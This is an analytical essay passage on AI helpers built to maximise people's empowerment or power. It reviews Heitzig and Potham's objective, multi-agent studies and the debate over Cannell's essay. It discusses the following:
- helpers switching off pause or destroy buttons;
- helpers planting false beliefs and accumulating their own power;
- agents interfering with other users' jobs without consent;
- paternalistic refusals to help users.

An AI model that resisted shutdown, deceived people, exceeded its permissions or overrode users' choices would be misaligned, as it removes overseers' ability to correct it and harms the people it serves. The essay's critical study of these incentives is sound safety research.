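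However, P requires much more information than a plain sum does. Suppose the helper's list divides Anna's goals twice as finely as Ben's, so that each of Anna's goals appears as two equally attainable ones. This adds 1 bit to Anna's score in every situation. A plain sum also rises by 1 bit everywhere, so the helper's choices stay the same. But with ξ = 2, Anna's term in P shrinks to a quarter, so the helper gives her much less weight than Ben for no good reason. Unlike a plain sum, P depends on who has more to begin with as well as on how much each person gains or loses. It is hard to compare people's levels using lists of goals that may differ in detail.

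A mistake about one person can also dominate the total. If a hundred people each have 5 bits and the helper wrongly estimates one of them at 0, that person accounts for over 90% of the sum when ξ is 2. The same would happen if the estimate were correct but the person had chosen to give up most of their options, for example by moving into room 1 for good. The helper would then put most of its effort into reopening those options.

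Under disempowerment focus, adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. With ξ = 1, a single person with 1 bit gives P = 1, and adding a second such person lowers it to 0. A helper that could affect how many people there are, or who counts as a person, would score higher with fewer of them. Dividing the sum by the number of people would avoid the penalty for adding someone with typical power, but it would violate the axiom. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large populations and leave them for later work.

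These problems are less serious if P serves as a limit on what the helper may do. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham mention a helper that assists its current user but may not take actions that are likely to reduce aggregate power in the long run. This limit suits a helper with one recipient and many bystanders better than maximising P does, because the helper wouldn't have to spend its time on whoever seemed to have the fewest options. It still wouldn't protect each bystander separately, since gains to the recipient could offset a bystander's loss wherever P allows the trade-off.

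Heitzig and Potham left experiments with several people to a later paper. The results from Disempower-Grid can't substitute for those experiments, because they concern empowerment, while P is built on individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that these measures are far from interchangeable even when only one person is involved. A person's power also includes the ability to affect other people's options, which Heitzig and Potham did not study. If a helper gives one resident the only key to a shared building, that resident becomes more powerful, but P reflects a problem only if the other residents' chances of reaching their goals go down.

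### Influence between agents and control by the whole group

The objectives so far score each person separately. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) used two measures that apply to pairs or groups to train teams of agents that share one reward. Such agents may come to rely on their partners always doing the same thing, and then fail when one does something else.

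In the game companion, *transfer empowerment* measured influence on what the other agent senses. Here it measures influence on the other agent's next action. It is zero when an agent ignores its partner, because nothing the partner does can change the agent's behaviour. Training an agent to increase transfer empowerment therefore makes it more responsive but doesn't ensure that its responses are good, so the researchers added transfer empowerment to the task reward rather than using it alone.

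*Joint empowerment* is the capacity of a single channel from all the agents' actions together to the next state. Yang and colleagues credit their joint objective to this paper, but theirs adds the capacities of two separate channels, which can give a very different result. Suppose two people each have a switch for the same staircase light, and flipping either switch changes the light. If each person is equally likely to flip their switch or leave it, neither can alone change the probability that the light ends up on, so their individual empowerments sum to 0 bits. Acting together, they control the light completely, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit.

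Joint empowerment measures what a group could do if its members coordinated perfectly. It is the wrong measure for protecting a bystander because it doesn't depend on who has control. If one of the two switches stopped working, joint empowerment would still be 1 bit, even though one person could no longer do anything.

Both measures worked well as training aids for teams in experiments from 2020. In one task, an agent had to find one of six landmarks by following messages from a partner, who could send only five symbols and was the only one able to see the obstacles. Adding transfer empowerment raised the share of episodes in which the agent reached the target from 40.5% to 61.1%, and lowered the share in which it hit an obstacle from 49.4% to 31.1%. In an easier version with three landmarks and three symbols, adding it made no real difference.

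In another task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The collision rate was 53.3% with a standard method for training teams and 13.3% when the reward included joint empowerment. Agents that are about to collide have little room to manoeuvre, which lowers their joint empowerment, so they earn more reward by keeping apart. The same bonus also more than halved collisions among three simulated cars.

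The paper presents these results as evidence of robustness to other agents' changing behaviour. The agents did keep changing while they trained together, but the researchers didn't test them with new partners, and they list testing with people as future work. The results are stronger evidence of better coordination within a team than of an ability to adapt to new partners.

### Groups that maximise empowerment

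*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, from April 2026, used two simulations to test what happens when every agent in a group maximises empowerment and has no task. In both, an *egoistic* agent raises its own empowerment and an *altruistic* one raises that of a chosen other agent.

The first simulation had two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment measured control over its own angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the top together, but each generally had less empowerment than a single dominant agent would. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one reached the top across a much wider range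 of strengths, including some at which it had been too weak to do so when both were egoistic.

The study's clearest success for altruistic empowerment involved only one helper and one recipient. The second simulation modelled a flock of agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up heading in one direction, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. With 125 egoistic agents, average empowerment stayed much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

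The researchers then had the rest of a flock of 100 maximise the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock, which lined up in one direction. The followers gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. In Disempower-Grid, serving one person disempowered a bystander, whereas here the helpers disempowered themselves. That may be acceptable for robots, but it would not be if the followers were people, or assistants acting on behalf of other people.

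These particular patterns may not generalise, because the agents' objective depended only on heading and, according to the paper, measuring something else should produce different behaviour. In an older study, agents that maximised the number of different views they might have in future formed flocks that stayed together and moved in the same direction.

### When the others learn and respond

The paper on groups calculates a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium concerns only the hypothetical actions used to measure empowerment. When an agent decides what to do, it still assumes that the others will do nothing, so the agents don't adapt to one another's strategies. The people in Disempower-Grid don't adapt either, since their policies are fixed.

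Suppose two people share a building, and each has a helper that serves only them. Each person has 2 bits of empowerment. By shutting a door, a helper can add 0.5 bits to its own recipient's empowerment and take 1 bit from the other person's. If the other helper's behaviour never changes, shutting the door always gains the helper's recipient 0.5 bits. But once both helpers have learned to shut doors, each person has 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits, less than the 2 they started with. If both helpers maximised the sum, or P, they would leave the doors open.

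If the helpers meet repeatedly, each could also learn to leave its door open only as long as the other does. A helper trained against a fixed partner would have no reason to expect its partner to reciprocate, so it would learn to shut the door. Heitzig and Potham's helper can do somewhat better because its model of people can include how they respond to the helper's past actions, but the model does not include people who work out the helper's policy in advance and plan around it.

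*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single language model agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents knew their users' requests, so the study tested helpers that knew their users' goals, not measures of options. In one of the four settings, 4 to 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of the same model achieved 30% if the agents could send each other messages and 7% if they could not.

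Some of the agents treated other users much as the helper in Disempower-Grid treated the bystander. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while those running Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually had a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario without it, so an objective that only adds up results across people would encourage it.

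Much of the teams' loss came instead from many agents doing nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent that directed the others improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams with 4 or 8 users did better than the single agent. In a clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, clearer instructions alone raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Success required both booking the urgent appointment and finding a new one for the patient who had lost theirs, so the measure of success itself protected the person the agent was not serving.

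## What a helper that maximises another's options is driven to do

Training a helper to increase someone's options can encourage behaviour that nobody planned. Heitzig and Potham worked out what behaviour their own objective would encourage. They proved some results in toy models with one person and a few actions, and proposed the rest as hypotheses. Their only experiment, the grid world with the locked door, tested none of them.

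### Long-term power

Aggregate power, P, describes people's situation at one moment. To compare whole futures, Heitzig and Potham define *long-term power* as

L = −log₂ E[(Σₜ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Pₜ is aggregate power t steps from now, γᵣ is the helper's discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. A higher η gives more weight to times when people have little power, and a higher ρ makes the helper more averse to uncertainty.

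Suppose there is one recipient, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and later steps count as much as earlier ones. If the recipient has 2 bits at each of two steps, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so L is 1. If it has 0 bits at the first step and 4 at the second, the sum is 1 + 1/16, so L is −0.09. Both cases total 4 bits, but the helper prefers the even spread. It therefore has little reason to leave someone helpless now to make them very powerful later. The axioms behind L also allow versions that ignore unevenness or favour it, but Heitzig and Potham chose to exclude those.

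The helper maximises L only *softly*. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action and βᵣ sets how strongly Q affects the choice. With βᵣ at 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, an action whose Q is one bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham argue for soft maximisation because the helper's model may be wrong, and because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation could push to undesirable extremes.

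Soft maximisation protects only against small errors. If a flaw in the measure makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than the alternative, the helper favours it by odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Soft maximisation also makes the helper choose the worse of two actions about 3% of the time when they differ by one bit. Over 100 such choices, it has a 95% chance of choosing badly at least once.

### Asking for confirmation

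Suppose the recipient wants the helper to do either A or B, but chooses the wrong one 10% of the time. The helper decides in advance how many times in a row the recipient must make the same choice before the helper acts. If the choices differ, the recipient starts again. Each choice takes one step, and the recipient's discount factor is 0.99.

If the helper acts on the first order, the recipient's goal-attainment capability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. With one confirmation, the helper does the wrong thing only if both choices are wrong, and capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation prevents a few more mistakes but takes longer, so capability falls to 0.958. The helper therefore asks for one confirmation. By the same formula, it would ask for two at an error rate of 30%, and for none at 50%, when the recipient's choices carry no information.

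A helper that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask the recipient to confirm an order, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes. A helper that infers goals could ask only when a mistake is likely. If the recipient has wanted A on 95% of past occasions, an order for A is almost certainly right, but an order for B is a slip about two times in three, so the helper needs to check only orders for B.

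The formula includes the time questions take but not the annoyance they cause. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes agents whose only aim is to let a person understand, correct and stop them. In one of its stories, an agent that has to tidy up keeps asking questions until asking more would break an earlier instruction to be less bothersome.

### Making commitments

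A *commitment* is a binding limit on what the helper will do later, such as a promise to do what a button's label says. Suppose two unlabelled buttons each make the helper open a door to a different room. The recipient has to guess which button to press, so its capability is 0.5 for each room, and its individual power at ζ = 2 is −1 bit. If the helper labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, individual power rises to 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the recipient knows.

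Heitzig and Potham proved a general version for one perfectly rational person. A helper that fully maximises L never loses, and usually gains, by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. In the 2025 version, the incentive to commit came instead from having the helper assume that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. They acknowledged that they chose this assumption for its effect on the helper, not for realism.

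The proof assumes that the helper's model of the world is correct. If the model is wrong, a binding commitment could stop the helper from changing course when it discovers the error. The helper can also rarely explain a whole policy to someone. For a helper with only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and finding the best policy for each group. Someone with an unusual goal might then find that no button serves it well. A helper that inferred the goal correctly would do better for that person, but people can't plan around a guess that the helper might revise.

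### Pause and destroy buttons

In another toy model, the helper can switch a pause button and a destroy button on or off. Each working button gives the recipient one more bit of power, since it adds a choice. But pressing either one stops the helper's assistance, temporarily or for good. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most cases the helper leaves the pause button on and the destroy button off. It switches both off if the recipient is too likely to pause it, or would lose too much power while it is paused.

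In the simulation, the recipient has 100 bits with the helper's assistance and 90 without. The pause button stays on as long as the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step. However, the calculation doesn't match the definition of L, because it raises the number of bits to the power −ξη, whereas the definition raises 2 to the power (−ξη × number of bits). Under the definition, with ξ and η at 1 and γᵣ at 0.99, the helper tolerates a much smaller chance of a pause when a lot of power is at stake.

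| Power lost during a pause | Highest chance of a pause per step at which the button stays on |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any |
| 2 bits | 34% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

The conclusion about the destroy button still holds after the correction. If the recipient loses 2 bits without the helper and has a 5% chance of pausing it, the helper leaves the destroy button enabled only if the chance of the button being used is below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

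The helper's tolerance therefore falls as people rely on it more, or as it overestimates how useful it is. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether a refusal to be paused or destroyed is undesirable, since the helper refuses only when refusing raises L. But people want an off-switch mainly in case the helper's model or objective is wrong, in which case L is wrong too.

Goal inference has an advantage here. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that a robot unsure of what a person wants has a reason to leave its off-switch working, because a rational person presses it only when the robot is about to do harm, so the robot can learn from the press. In the toy model, by contrast, the chance of a press is fixed regardless of how well the helper behaves. The advantage shrinks as a goal-inferring robot becomes more certain of what the person wants, and a robot with a fixed reward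 usually has a reason to disable the switch.

### False beliefs and the helper's own power

The next two incentives are conjectures. Heitzig and Potham expect that the helper might give people false beliefs about one another where accurate ones would lead to worse results. Suppose a lift breaks down in a building with ten residents, and reporting it is a nuisance. Even if the residents judge one another correctly, sometimes nobody reports it because each is counting on the others. If the helper told each resident that nobody else would report it, they might all do so. Their beliefs would then be false, but everyone could get home more easily, and L would be higher.

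The proposed remedy is to penalise the gap between what people believe about each other and what the helper's model predicts, which would also give the helper a reason to share that model. The penalty would not cover lies about anything else, including the helper itself. Direct reward specification and goal inference have the same weakness unless the reward includes honesty. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, honesty follows from the agent's aim, since people cannot correct an agent that misleads them. In one of the stories, a person asks an agent whether it crumpled a piece of paper, and the agent gives its best guess at the truth.

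The second conjecture is that the helper may gain more power than it gives. If it does research and shares the results, it may be the only one able to understand some of them. L has no term for the helper's own power, so nothing discourages this as long as people's power also rises. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this would be a problem, but the helper's extra power would at least make a later mistake harder to correct. The other approaches offer no protection, because extra power is useful to a helper with almost any objective.

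### Power that people never spend

In the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), the blogger Jacob Cannell makes the boldest case for giving this kind of objective to AI that surpasses people. He argues that, over a long enough time, the best plan for almost any set of values begins with gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that gives people these things serves their values without having to learn them in detail. Human values also change, so a detailed model of them would go out of date. Cannell concedes that an AI trying to empower people would start by gaining power for itself, so at first nobody could distinguish it from a selfish one.

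This is instrumental convergence applied to someone else, and it has the weaknesses described earlier. In the discussion below the essay, Charlie Steiner added a more specific objection. He wrote that such an AI would oppose people using their power for anything they value, because using it might mean losing it. The AI would prefer to persuade or alter people until they wanted power for its own sake. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) makes the same point about humanity as a whole. People want power in order to have friendship, beauty and fun, and the AI would not want them to "cash in" their power for these things. For example, if a system of automatic contracts worked better than trust, the AI might remove people's capacity for trust.

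Cannell offered two main replies. The first is to maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date. An AI that maximises their empowerment in 2048 has no reason to influence what they do with it in 2049, and Byrnes agreed that this would remove his specific problem. But until 2048 the AI would still have a reason to discourage anything that used up power, including having children. The second reply is to use empowerment for the long term and a learned model of people's values for the short term. This again requires inferring people's goals, and Byrnes suspects that with a good enough model of their values, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or harmful.

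In another comment on the essay, an AI can spend Monday either gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday or making the person want more power, so that they gather more themselves. The commenter could not see how a formula for empowerment would favour the first. Heitzig and Potham's helper has less reason to change what people want, because it treats all the goals on its list alike, whatever the person wants now. But it does have a reason to change how well people pursue their goals. The 2025 version lets people's rationality depend on the situation, so the helper gains by creating situations in which they think more clearly. It might let someone sleep before a decision, or it might do something far more intrusive.

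In a further counterexample, an AI puts a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be enormous, although they could not bring about anything they wanted. Their individual power would be low, as it should be, because they have almost no chance of working out which input leads to which goal. *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023) attributes the problem to the difficulty of defining power and proposes maximising the diversity of states in the universe instead. That measure would not account for who controls those states, which is the problem in the box example.

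### Choices that close doors

One reader cited the lunar lander copilot that hovered instead of landing as evidence that empowerment is unsafe to maximise. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that with limited fuel and years of life after landing, landing safely preserves the most options. This is a fair answer for landing because landing opens up new options later, but it doesn't address choices that close options permanently, such as publishing a book in its final form or moving into one room for good.

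Heitzig and Potham's helper can delay such a choice, but it cannot block it forever without losing what it is trying to protect, because a recipient that can never enter any room has no capability for any of them. Suppose the recipient in the four-room example will stay in whichever room it enters, and the helper must announce once, at the start, how long the doors will remain shut. A longer wait lowers the recipient's power slightly at first, because later goals count for less, but it also postpones the moment when that power falls to zero. If both discount factors are 0.99, ζ is 2, and ξ, η and ρ are 1, L is highest with a wait of about 55 steps.

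The confirmation result avoids this problem by assuming that γᵣ is 0, so the helper cares only about the recipient's current power. Heitzig and Potham reported in 2025 that a more patient helper asks for confirmation more often. A helper that knew the recipient's goal, or inferred it correctly, would open the right door at once.

### Dangerous options

Heitzig and Potham also conjecture, without a formal analysis, that the helper would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person very unlikely to come to harm. For example, suppose a motorcycle would raise someone's power from 5 bits to 6, but a crash would permanently reduce it to 0. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and any crash would happen immediately, the helper would provide the motorcycle only if the chance of a crash were below 1.6%. A helper that maximised the expected number of bits would accept a chance of up to almost 17%.

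The limit also gets stricter as people gain power. If the motorcycle raised someone's power from 10 bits to 11, the helper would accept a risk of only 0.05%. It would be most protective of people who already have many options, even if they understood the danger and wanted to take the risk.

Heitzig and Potham expect even more caution about the means of harming others, because aggregate power gives extra weight to whoever would end up with the least power. But if the helper's list of goals includes injuring a neighbour, that goal counts as much as making dinner, and whether the helper hands over a kitchen knife depends on how someone wrote the list. Goal inference does better, since a person chopping onions is probably cooking, but its mistakes would be serious when someone hides their intentions. A written reward can forbid certain items, but only those the designer thought of.

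### Options that last only while the helper works

A helper can raise someone's power by doing everything for them. A person whom the helper drives wherever they want to go can reach as many places as someone who has learned to drive. Their situations differ only when the helper breaks down, and L doesn't account for this unless the helper's model includes that possibility.

Heitzig and Potham propose that the helper assume, at each step, a small chance that it will stop working, temporarily or permanently. In a stronger version, it also assumes a chance that it will become corrupt and start to minimise people's power.

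Suppose someone has 6 bits while the helper drives them around, but would have only 1 bit if the helper failed permanently. If they learned to drive, they would have 5 bits whether or not the helper failed. With the same settings as before and γᵣ at 0.99, the helper prefers to teach them to drive as soon as the assumed chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 3,000 per step. A little pessimism about failure can therefore change the helper's behaviour considerably. It would also make the pause button safer, because a person who depends less on the helper loses less when it pauses.

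This remedy is an advantage of measuring options. A helper trained only to get someone to their destination has no reason to teach them to drive, and neither does one that infers the destination from their behaviour. A designer could add independence to the reward, but would have to think of it first. But some people would rather be driven, and a helper that assumed it might fail would still have a reason to press lessons on them.

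### Protecting autonomy from the person who has it

Most of these cases involve a conflict between letting people choose now and keeping them able to choose later. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Under L, the answer to the first question depends on the values of parameters, mainly γᵣ and η, so the second is left to whoever sets them.

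*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an assistant that will not let its user buy meat. This holds the user to a standard they don't share, and if it is coercion, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that set the constraint. In this example a designer wrote the norm into the AI, but a discount factor can have the same effect. A helper with a high γᵣ could refuse to help someone spend their savings on a year of travel, even though nobody wrote a rule against it.

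The hardest case in the debate over Cannell's essay was a person who decides to end a very long life. Cannell accepted that an AI maximising that person's empowerment would always oppose that decision. He argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide, and gave the example of a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour and would earlier have wanted someone to intervene. Another commenter replied that several countries permit euthanasia and that it can be the right choice. The man's earlier wish makes the tumour example persuasive, but a measure of options cannot distinguish him from someone with a terminal illness and a settled, considered decision to die, since death would leave both with no options. Goal inference could distinguish them in principle, but a mistake would be irreversible.

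JenniferRM, the commenter who raised the case, suggested that an AI should offer people ways to gain power and act only with their permission. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* takes a similar position. Its ideal agent might suggest a trip to the shops if it suspected a person needed food, but it would not go without being asked. Such an agent avoids most of the paternalism described here, but it would also leave the door shut for a recipient who never thought to ask.
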